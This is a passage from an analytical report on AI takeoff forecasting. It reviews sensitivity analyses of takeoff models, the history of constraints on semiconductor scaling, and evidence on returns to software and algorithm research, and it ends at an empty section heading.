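Sobol indices can also account for interactions. Return to the laboratory that needs both better choice of experiments and shorter experiments, and suppose that each has an independent 50% chance. Let Y be 1 if both happen and 0 otherwise. Each condition has a first-order index of one third. The remaining third belongs to neither alone, because the value of one depends on whether the other holds. The total index includes this shared part:

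S_Ti = 1 − Var(E[Y | X_~i]) / Var(Y)

Here X_~i stands for every uncertain number except X_i. Each condition has a total index of two thirds, and the two indices sum to more than 1 because each includes the interaction. Studying a number in isolation is unwise when there is a big gap between its first-order and total indices.

These divisions of the variance assume that the uncertain numbers are independent. If laboratories that buy many chips also tend to hire many researchers, the analysis can't cleanly divide the variance between the two.

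### Davidson's 2023 model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents an early, detailed model of AI takeoff, defined as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. In the model, growth in effective training compute moves AI from the first level to the second. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective training compute as 20% automation, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

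With every parameter set to its best-guess value, takeoff lasted about five years. Across 10,000 Monte Carlo runs, the median was 2.9 years, and 80% of runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median was lower partly because the model excluded impossible combinations of parameters. If full automation needs little training compute, the gap between the compute needed for partial and full automation cannot be enormous. Excluding runs that combined the two left a median gap of about 2,000-fold. The sampling also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

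Davidson then moved each parameter from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He ranked seven by their effect on takeoff speed:

1. The training compute needed for full automation.
2. The gap between 20% and full automation.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work.
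6. How much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research.
7. How far longer thinking by AI can make up for less training.

The top two describe how hard the technology is to build. They matter to a forecaster, but a laboratory cannot relieve them by acquiring more of any resource. The limits on parallel work and the tasks left to people are closer to constraints in the sense used here. Compute for experiments is not on the list, although it can limit software progress in the model. Its absence is weak evidence against a compute bottleneck in a software intelligence explosion, because chips improve and spending on them grows in this model.

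The ranking also depends on which outcome the model forecasts. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a larger gap between it and the requirement for 20% automation slows takeoff but brings full automation forward, because weaker AI starts helping with research sooner. If the requirement for 20% automation stays fixed, a larger gap means full automation needs more compute and comes later. Changing one number is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst says what stays fixed.

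Epoch AI, which coded the model, calls the sensitivity analysis "superficial" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson's original parameters put full automation around 2040, but *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) finds that newer data on compute and algorithms move the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Davidson and Houlden's four parameters

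Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start their simulation when AI has fully automated AI research. They imagine 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher, all as capable as that researcher and thinking 30 times faster. The laboratory's compute stays constant. Software progress jumps by some initial factor, after which each doubling of software takes

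2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the doubling before. Here r is the returns to research, and p is the number of times the pace doubles when the amount of parallel labour doubles. Progress accelerates while r is above 1. The model lowers r steadily as software improves, until it reaches zero at the physical limits of software.

The table gives each parameter's range. The last column shows how much progress the first year would bring if that parameter moved across its range while the others stayed at their medians. These figures follow from the paper's equations and are rounded to whole years of overall AI progress at the 2020–2024 pace. With all four parameters at their medians, the first year would bring about four years of progress.

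| Parameter | Low | Median | High | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | 1 to 7 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1 to 11 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | 3 to 5 |
| Effect of more parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | about 4 throughout |

Returns to research matter most on this measure, followed by the initial speed-up. The last row is misleading, though, because the median r of 1.2 is close to 1, where the exponent is zero and p has no effect. If r is 2.4, the pace of progress first doubles after about 3 to 11 doublings of software, depending on p. Varying one parameter at a time around the medians would therefore miss p's large effect in the explosive cases.

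In their Monte Carlo runs, Davidson and Houlden find a 57% chance that at least three years of progress happen within one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years do. For the same gains within four months, the chances are 41% and 12%. They advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

Scarce research compute affects two of the four parameters, although none of them is named for it. The estimate of the initial speed-up relies partly on researchers' guesses about how much limited compute would hold them back. Davidson and Houlden also lower their estimate of r from 4 to 3 because compute would no longer be growing. They keep the elasticity of substitution at 1 throughout. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4 instead, progress could not exceed 5.7 times today's pace, which would rule out about 60% of the speed-ups in their simulation. The fixed elasticity could therefore affect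 the forecast more than anything the sensitivity analysis varies.

The ranges involve a lot of judgement. For r, Davidson and Houlden begin with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. They double it because better training also makes AI more capable, and raise it again to 4 for improvements made after training. Three downward adjustments then bring it to 1.2, and they set the bounds at a third of that value and three times it. With that range, r starts above 1 in 58% of draws. Without the last adjustment, which allows for returns worsening by 2030, the median would be 1.7 and r would start above 1 in 74% of draws.

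### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, by Kwa's count. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* says that only some are based on data and calls the others "intuitive guesses". The model first forecasts an automated coder, then an AI with the research taste of the best human researchers, and finally superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost every cognitive task.

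The forecast date of the automated coder depends mostly on how the model extrapolates METR's time horizon. Kwa reports that changing one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the date from 2028 to 2049. Settling this disagreement about how to interpret a benchmark would not identify a shortage in any laboratory.

The analysis of the later stage, from automated coder to superintelligence, is more informative about constraints. The length of this stage is most sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. In 38% of the simulations, improvements in taste alone outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and each doubling of research speed comes faster than the last. With median parameters, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before.

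Two other influential parameters concern compute. One is how much research would slow down with a tenth of today's compute for experiments. The other is how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour. The modellers' 90% interval for this second parameter runs from 2 to 201, which covers almost every position in the dispute about compute bottlenecks. It ranks highly mostly because it is so uncertain, just as compute explained 88% of the variance in the example above without having the larger marginal effect.

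AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the later update that year, his colleague Eli Lifland raised the parameter for improvement in AI's research taste from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing results from a then-unpublished evaluation. The other two forecasters use 2.69 and 3. This parameter matters most for the later stage, and the team's highest value is about 30% above its lowest.

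Kwa built a simpler version with eight parameters. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research is late 2032. His sensitivity analysis comes closest to the Sobol approach. For each value of one parameter, he samples the others and plots the median date, which is E[Y | X_i] with a median in place of the mean.

Two parameters delay automation most. One is how quickly software improvements get harder to find, with a range of 0.3 to 1. The other is how much AI has to improve to automate more of the work, with the efficiency gain needed to move from 50% to 73% automation ranging from 4.5 to 67 times. The other parameters, including labour's share of the combined exponent on labour and compute (0.12 to 0.35), have modest effects.

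The balance of labour and compute may still be important. With those shares, Kwa's model assumes that 1% more compute raises research output about two to seven times as much as 1% more labour. The date hardly responds to the share because both inputs are growing fast. Automation multiplies labour, and compute grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029. The analysis leaves that growth in place, so it can't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

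### Constraints that a model leaves out

A sensitivity analysis cannot rank a constraint that the model leaves out. For example, the forecasters who later built the AI Futures Model published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. Its timelines model treated labour as the only input to software research, so varying every parameter in it would have revealed nothing about the effect of compute for experiments.

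When they replaced that model, their median-parameter forecast for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder, became about five years later. New parameter estimates accounted for one of those years, and slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for another. Two more came from a smaller effect of early automation, partly because the old model had neglected diminishing returns and contained a bug. Adding compute for experiments to the model accounted for the remaining year. Structural changes and corrections therefore had about three times the effect of the new parameter estimates.

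Until 2026, the replacement also omitted the time needed to train a new model before a better algorithm could be of use. Simulating the training runs made the predicted takeoff slower, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* warns that there may be similar gaps the forecasters haven't thought of.

Forecasters adjust for some known gaps by hand. Lifland moves his dates later because data might be scarcer than the model assumes. Another forecaster gives each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for takeoff, to allow for unknown sequential steps. These adjustments are better than ignoring the gaps, but they reflect how strong the forecaster already believed each constraint to be. None of the models in this section includes Trammell's limit on parallel work, since they all treat the penalty for working in parallel as constant.

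A partial remedy is to estimate the same quantity using models with different structures. Davidson and Houlden tried two variants. Adding retraining time hardly changed the chance of three years' progress in one year, which was 57% compared with 56% in the matching run without it. In this variant, though, laboratories use part of their software progress to shorten training runs, so retraining never becomes a fixed delay. In the second variant, automation increases gradually until it is complete. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, but this variant also assumed higher returns and more distant limits, so the new structure may not explain the increase.

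Agreement between models is useful only if they could have given different results. AI Futures Project now forecasts the automated coder in three ways, from time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue, and all three give similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own parameters. The three methods also feed into the same model of what happens after coding is automated, so their agreement is no evidence about which constraint comes next. Kwa's similar date is only slightly more independent, because he adapted the AI Futures Model and took many of his ranges from other forecasts.

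Modellers could identify constraints better if they recorded not only when each simulation reaches superintelligence but also which input has the largest marginal effect each year, and then counted how often each input ranks first. Tadepalli came close to this by counting how often efficiency was a tighter constraint than capability in simulations. Repeating such a count in models with different values of σ, fixed training times or a limit on coordination would show whether the leading constraint changes with the model's structure. The count would still cover only the constraints that modellers had thought to include.

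## Evidence from the history of computer hardware

Computer chips are a long-running example of a technology that helps to improve itself, because engineers design and test new chips on computers that contain older ones. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. The usual form of Moore's law is that this number doubles about every two years.

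Moore himself revised the pace after asking where the growth came from. *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* (Irei) recounts that he divided the 65,000-fold growth up to 1975 into a factor of 640 from larger chips and finer features and a factor of 100 from better circuits and devices. He thought better circuits and devices could contribute only another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years. His forecast was right, and more accurate than many later ones based on far more data. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, calculated that the transistor count of Intel's leading processors had doubled every 1.96 years since the first one.

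### Returns to chip research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; final version 2020) measures how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. It treats a technology's growth rate as research effort multiplied by research productivity. If productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep chip density growing at the same percentage rate forever.

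The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the output. A doubling every two years is continuous growth of (ln 2)/2, or about 35% a year.
2. Measure the input. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average earnings of college-educated men in the United States. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have hired. It rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year.
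3. Divide output by input. The growth rate stayed the same while effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.
4. Divide the two growth rates. 35/6.8 gives returns to research of about 5, meaning that density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort.

The last step uses annual effort, but cumulative effort grows at the same rate if annual effort has grown exponentially for a long time.

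Returns of 5 are very high, even though research productivity in chips fell 18-fold. For the US economy as a whole, the figures in the same paper imply returns of about 0.3. Research productivity fell faster in chips only because firms increased their chip research so quickly that they used up the easier ideas sooner. A rapid fall in research productivity is therefore weak evidence that ideas are the main constraint.

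The estimate depends on whose research counts. The table applies step 4 to several of the paper's alternatives.

| Research included | Growth in effort, 1971–2014 | Annual growth | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: spending weighted by each firm's share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad: all research by chip firms, less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
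| Intel alone, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The last row is the least credible, because Intel was tiny in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes this as a general problem with young fields, where a narrow measure of effort starts near zero and so grows very fast. The paper also says that dividing one growth rate by another is good only for rough estimates.

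*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses returns of about 5.2 for hardware, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. This separate estimate, which Davidson made from data on graphics chips for 2006–2022, is close to the baseline. However, *GATE* uses a central estimate of 0.4 for λ, the exponent for duplicated work, while Bloom and colleagues assume 1. Doubling research effort would initially raise the pace of progress by only 32% with a λ of 0.4, but would double it with a λ of 1. When research effort and hardware performance both grow steadily, the data show the ratio of their growth rates but little about λ.

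### Why chip progress did not accelerate

With returns of 5, chip technology easily passes the test for explosive growth. Suppose computers had done all the research since 1971, and the number of automated researchers had doubled whenever chip density did. By the formula in Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling would have taken 0.57 times as long as the one before if λ is 1, or 0.80 times if λ is 0.4. Density actually doubled about every two years for four decades.

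The most likely reason is that computers took over only part of the work. Software that turned abstract designs into circuits made engineers more productive, but firms still needed people, equipment and trial production, and those inputs grew slowly. Tadepalli's model gives the same result for AI that becomes more efficient at its own tasks without taking over the remaining ones.

The trend may also have been steady because the industry partly chose its pace. Bloom and colleagues note that many chip research programmes treated the doubling of density as a target. If firms spent whatever it took to meet the target and little more, the steady trend does not show how fast research could have gone. This objection weakens the returns estimate less, because the estimate still describes what each doubling cost.

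Neither figure shows which input was scarcest. Bloom and colleagues convert total spending on engineers and equipment into a single number of researchers, which can't distinguish a shortage of engineers from a shortage of equipment. Their measure also leaves out improvements in tools. If a design computer becomes twice as fast at the same price, measured effort stays the same and the gain appears as higher research productivity. Without better computers, research productivity would presumably have fallen by more than a factor of 18.

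### Heat and the end of Dennard scaling

For thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. The engineer Robert Dennard explained why in 1974, and the pattern is called Dennard scaling. If designers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by a factor of 1.4, twice as many fit in the same area. Each can switch 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power, so the chip produces no more heat than before.

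Dennard scaling depends on the voltage falling as transistors shrink. A transistor's power is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), its switching frequency and the square of its voltage. If the voltage stays the same, the 1.4-fold fall in capacitance and the 1.4-fold rise in frequency cancel out. Each transistor then uses as much power as before, so a chip with twice as many produces twice the heat.

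Intel's engineers foresaw the power problem. Fred Pollack wrote in a 1999 presentation that "the constraint is power – not manufacturability". Gelsinger showed in 2001 that existing trends would lead to impossible power consumption by 2008. He recommended putting several processors on one chip and adding special-purpose circuits. Yet he ended the same paper by predicting 20 to 30 GHz processors by 2010. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* lists an earlier goal of 10 GHz by 2005.

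Intel reached the limit in 2004. In May it cancelled a processor called Tejas. An early sample had a reported power rating of 150 watts at only 2.8 GHz, according to TechSpot. Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) reports that the company acknowledged a "thermal wall" the same month. The thinnest parts of its transistors were only five or six layers of atoms thick and leaked current even when switched off. Intel dropped its planned 4 GHz Pentium in October. More than a decade later, Irei described typical clock speeds as a little over 3 GHz.

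Intel's engineers had therefore identified the right constraint five years early and still overestimated clock speed by a factor of five to ten. An earlier underestimate probably encouraged them. In 1989 Intel had predicted that processors would run at over 250 MHz in 2000, which was far too low, and Gelsinger cited that forecast when he made his new one. His other prediction, of a billion transistors on a chip by 2010, held up well because density kept growing after clock speed stopped rising.

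Pollack observed that a new processor design typically used twice the area of its predecessor for 1.4 times the performance. Two smaller processors in that area could do nearly twice the work, but only if programmers could divide it between them. Once chipmakers responded to the power limit by using several smaller processors, performance depended partly on how much work could run in parallel, which is close to the limit Trammell proposes for automated research.

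### Slow memory

A processor also has to wait for data. Gelsinger reports that processor frequency rose 50-fold in the 1990s, while the frequency of the connection to external memory rose less than tenfold. The time needed to fetch data from main memory hardly changed, so the number of instructions a processor could execute during a single fetch rose from a few to hundreds.

Amdahl's law also applies to memory. If a program initially spends 10% of its time waiting for memory and its computing becomes 50 times faster, the whole program runs only 8.5 times faster. It then spends 85% of its time waiting, so memory has become the main constraint even though it is no slower than before.

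Engineers expected this gap to cap performance, but they could partly compensate for it by keeping more data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the processor itself. They could also let a processor work on a second task while the first waited for data, which Gelsinger estimated would raise throughput by 30% or more for about 10% more circuitry. These remedies kept computers improving but did not remove the constraint. When Intel abandoned the 4 GHz Pentium, Silicon Semiconductor (2004) mentioned slow memory as a further argument against faster processors, since they would still have to wait for data.

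The density of main memory is still growing slowly, at about a doubling per decade, according to *the pace of progress 4 years later*, a review of an earlier forecast about AI hardware. Its author had expected even slower growth. He had also hoped that one of many new memory technologies would relieve the memory shortage, but little more was heard of those projects, and manufacturers mostly built taller stacks of ordinary memory. He concludes that he overestimated how much it helps to have ten prospective solutions to one problem. A long list of ideas for getting around a compute shortage in AI research deserves similar caution.

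### The wait for extreme-ultraviolet light

Chipmakers print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. According to a University of Washington lecture on the future of chips, people in 1998 expected the wavelength of light to end Moore's law within three to five years. Intel planned to switch to extreme-ultraviolet light, which it expected to need for features of 70 nanometres, according to AnandTech.

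Intel introduced 65-nanometre chips in January 2006 and reached 14 nanometres by 2015, both without extreme-ultraviolet light, which manufacturers began using in volume production only around 2019. In the meantime, they learned to print finer features by using several passes per layer, each adding part of the pattern. This was slower and more expensive than a single exposure.

The engineers were right that the new light source would be hard to develop and that older methods would struggle, but they were wrong to treat the new source as indispensable. To judge whether a missing tool is the binding constraint, an analyst also needs to know how much the next-best method costs and how much progress it allows. In chipmaking, the cost of such workarounds rose along with many other costs. A leading factory cost more than $2 billion in 2001 and about $14 billion in 2015.

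### The roadmaps' record

The semiconductor industry tried to identify its future constraints systematically. The US industry association organised the first technology roadmap in 1992, and engineers from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. Each edition set targets for the next 15 years. Expert groups coloured a target white if manufacturers already had a solution, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody did. Engineers called a row of red cells the "red brick wall".

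This was possible because the experts could use Dennard scaling to calculate each future generation's dimensions, voltages and other properties from a single scaling factor. They could then check where existing materials and machines would fail.

Irei follows the target size of a memory cell through successive editions. In 2001, the red wall began 12 years ahead, at the 2013 target of 0.0041 square micrometres. Engineers found a solution by 2007, after a radical change to the transistor's structure. The 2013 edition listed a cell of 0.0047 square micrometres for that year and one of 0.00406 for 2014, so the industry passed the wall about a year late. In 2005, another wall stood at the 45-nanometre generation, where every target for the basic transistor process was red. Intel introduced 45-nanometre chips in 2007 and 32-nanometre chips in 2010.

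In the memory case, the experts correctly predicted that existing methods would run out. Anyone who took either predicted limit to mean that progress would stop was wrong. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and Irei doesn't calculate one. He finds that breakthroughs typically took 12 to 15 years to reach mass production, so a limit expected that far ahead left just enough time for one.

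The roadmaps also failed to anticipate how much power would limit clock speeds. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) shows that the 2001 edition had clock speeds doubling about every three years until 2010. The roadmap's long-run growth rate was not cut until 2007, three years after Intel's cancellations, when it went from 17% to 8% a year to reflect limits on power. The numbers were targets as well as predictions, though, and an ambitious target can be useful even if the industry misses it.

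### Why forecasts of the end failed

Many people who predicted the end of Moore's law assumed that manufacturers would keep using the same methods. They often identified the limits of those methods correctly but misjudged the alternatives. Companies also spent more on research. Kahng's second definition of a red brick is something that requires billions of dollars of research. Removing such bricks accounts for part of the 18-fold growth in research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured.

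The warnings may have helped prevent the problems they described. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Explores Next 15 Years of Chip Technology* (2014) describes the roadmap's aim as finding future obstacles so that companies and researchers can overcome them together. If a warning attracts funding and engineers then solve the problem, the failed forecast does not show that the problem was imaginary.

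*Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* argues that, after so many false alarms, people should be cautious about a new one unless it has qualitatively better support. That is sensible advice about dates, but weaker evidence that limits do not matter, because each escape cost more than the last and growth eventually slowed. The 2001 roadmap called for memory cells of 0.0019 square micrometres by 2016, but the 2017 edition set almost the same target for 2019 and showed the next red wall only four years away. Recent chips are only about 35% denser than Apple's 2020 M1, according to *the pace of progress 4 years later*, a gain that took about a year before the slowdown.

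*Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) describes a limit that slows progress only slightly at first and gradually becomes more restrictive. This description fits transistor density much better than clock speed, which stopped rising within a few years. AI chips kept improving quickly even as density growth slowed, because designers devoted more of each chip to the calculations that AI needs. A forecast about a constraint therefore has to specify which kind of progress the constraint limits.

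### What carries over to AI research

The main constraint on AI research will probably keep changing, as it did in chip development, so a laboratory should look for it again after each large improvement.

As in hardware, each further gain in AI probably takes more research effort, but the size of that increase can't be carried over from hardware. The same method, applied to Bloom and colleagues' figures, gives returns of about 5 for chip density and only 0.1 to 0.2 for corn yields. Because returns vary so much between fields, estimating them for AI algorithms requires data on algorithms.

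Constraints will be harder to foresee in AI than they were in chipmaking, because AI researchers have no equivalent of Dennard's rules for calculating what each part of the research process must achieve in ten years. They may also have less time to prepare. Chipmakers built new factories for each generation and spent a decade or more on major breakthroughs, whereas an AI laboratory can adopt a better algorithm as soon as it has tested it. Several constraints could therefore arise in succession before anyone had prepared for the second.

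A larger difference is that research effort on chips took about ten years to double, while the number of automated AI researchers could double much faster. Bloom and colleagues expect duplicated work to matter more when effort doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, so returns measured over four decades may exaggerate what a sudden surge would achieve. Chip firms also expanded their equipment along with their staff, so their history doesn't show what happens when cognitive labour grows a thousandfold and the hardware stays fixed, which is the case Davidson and Epoch AI disagree about.

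## Evidence from the history of software and algorithms

Software is a closer precedent than chips for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, because a better algorithm needs no new factory. Researchers usually measure software progress by efficiency, which doubles when an algorithm reaches the same performance with half the computation. By this measure, a loop that runs on software alone keeps accelerating only if returns to research are above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research input more than doubles efficiency.

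### Chess engines, vision and solvers

Erdil and colleagues estimated returns in five fields. Their best data cover Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into the increases in computer speed that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes. For the other fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people who had written relevant papers.

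| Field | Growth in efficiency | Returns | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

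The range for chess follows from a standard error of 0.15. Only the range for SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) lies entirely above 1, and its data are weak. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining Moore's law with another paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Chess also shows that the shortcut used for the chip estimates can be far off. Dividing the 55% growth in efficiency by the 23% growth in testing gives returns of 2.4, about three times the full statistical model's estimate of 0.83. The shortcut assumes that both have been growing steadily for a long time. With returns of 0.83, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency, so in this model most of Stockfish's rapid progress was temporary. Some of it came from a single idea,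 a small neural network for judging positions, which produced a visible jump in 2020.

The chess estimate uses the number of experiments as its input, whereas the other four use the number of people. In the fitted model, doubling the number of tests raises the pace of progress by 31%. That figure may not reflect the effect of testing alone, because the number of tests depends on how many ideas developers submit and how many machines are available to run them. Developers may also test more when the project looks promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside event that had changed the amount of testing without affecting progress in any other way, but found no usable one.

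### An estimate for AI

Eth and Davidson, in their Forethought report, start from estimated returns of 1.4 for computer vision, partly because an unpublished Epoch AI analysis suggested that returns for language models were at least as high. Like Davidson and Houlden, they adjust the estimate upward for greater capability and for improvements made after training, and they settle on a range of about 1 to 4.

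That range describes a period in which hardware was growing. For fixed hardware, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2. So the best-known estimate for AI includes values above and below the threshold, and uncertainty about research compute lowers it.

The vision figure measures the compute needed to train a model, but the number of automated researchers a laboratory can employ depends on the compute needed to run each one. For language models, Eth and Davidson cite a doubling of training efficiency every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The price of running a model of given ability halved every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins contributed to that. They choose a value between the two, 6 months, and assume it for both.

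Algorithms outside AI provide a check on these estimates. On large problems, the median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year, while computing employment and degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. The ratio of these rates implies returns of 4. But close to half of the families had hardly improved. Estimates from fields that people chose to study because those fields were advancing may therefore be too optimistic about a field whose progress is still under way.

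### Researchers and compute grew together

Counting authors but not their computers credits researchers with progress that came from more compute. Erdil and colleagues warn that growth in compute for experiments may be a missing input in estimates for software. In computer vision, a doubling every 9 months and the shortcut's returns of 1.45 imply that the number of authors grew by almost 90% a year. The table assumes that compute for experiments grew fourfold a year and that research effort is K^α × L^(1−α), where K is research compute and L is the number of researchers. It shows the returns for different values of α.

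| Weight on compute, α | Returns to both inputs together | Returns to researchers alone, with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.19 |

Every row fits the history of computer vision equally well, so the trend can't be used to choose between them. In the first row, doubling the number of researchers alone more than doubles efficiency, while in the last it achieves almost nothing without more machines. The figures in the right-hand column are too pessimistic if better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments.

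More years of data would not help much if researchers and compute kept growing in step. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb that when two variables have correlation c, only a fraction 1 − c² of the observations help to tell their effects apart. In data on the US economy, where research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, 67 years of data are about as informative as three years in which the two were uncorrelated. If researchers and compute in AI had a correlation of 0.97, ten years of data would be less informative than one such year.

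METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. After accounting for this growth in compute, he puts AI's share below 50%. The better a company balances research labor and compute, the harder it is to estimate from its history how much each contributes.

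### Gains that grow with scale

One way around this problem is to measure how much each innovation contributed to algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, such as better optimizers and ways of encoding word order, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because some innovations partly do the same job.

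Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied model size. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older type of network called the LSTM after 2017. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend gives an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets and, for an early type of Transformer, 352-fold at 2023 budgets.

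The second large gain came from correcting a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the rule in 2020, and a 2022 study known as Chinchilla found that it used too little data for large models. By 2023 the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, and the two large gains make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. A developer that stayed at 10^16 operations, a tiny training run, would have gained only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law.

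These figures depend on a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest network had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the figure of 352 considerably. The analysis also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scores on tasks. Still, the basic result is credible because the Transformer's advantage was already widening within the range the experiments covered.

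Measured progress can therefore continue after discovery has stopped. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Such a model is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any scale, but its advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year as developers spend more on training, even if nobody has a new idea.

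Some algorithms improve efficiency more at larger scales, so measuring progress while compute is also growing inflates estimates of the returns to software research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company had used only 10^25 operations with its 2026 algorithms, the 2025 algorithms could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

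Returns depend on the logarithm of the gain, so this correction lowers them by 24%, enough to turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9. Davidson expects the real correction to be smaller because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, which leaves less time for training compute to grow between comparisons. He asks them to publish the figures that would show how large it is. Eth and Davidson also raise a problem that even a perfect correction would not fix. Each new scale of hardware may have made new easy discoveries available, and that would stop if hardware were fixed.

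### How much compute a discovery takes

An algorithm whose benefits grow with scale makes training compute valuable. Whether it also makes research compute scarce depends on how large an experiment researchers need to notice the benefit.

Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute would also hinder discovery, because an important innovation can look modest, or even harmful, in a small test. Their two main cases give mixed support for this. The Transformer beat the LSTM almost eightfold in tiny models, so a small laboratory could have found it, though it would not have known how much the design would eventually be worth. Kaplan's rule went wrong partly because the experiments behind it were small, but later studies also blamed the way the researchers counted parameters and a fixed setting in the training schedule. More careful work could have avoided both of these problems without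 more compute.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in pretraining Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total computation that went into developing it and the capacity of the hardware used. Half of the innovations would have been possible under a strict cap, set either at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or at the capacity of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

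Barnett's study doesn't weight innovations by their benefit, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. The difference could be large, because Gundlach and colleagues found that a few changes provide most of the gain. Counting only the compute behind successful ideas also leaves out the compute used on failures, which is a large part of the total if researchers can't predict which ideas will work. The study does show that many useful ideas need little compute, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a compute shortage would stop algorithmic progress altogether.

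### The decline in near-frontier experiments

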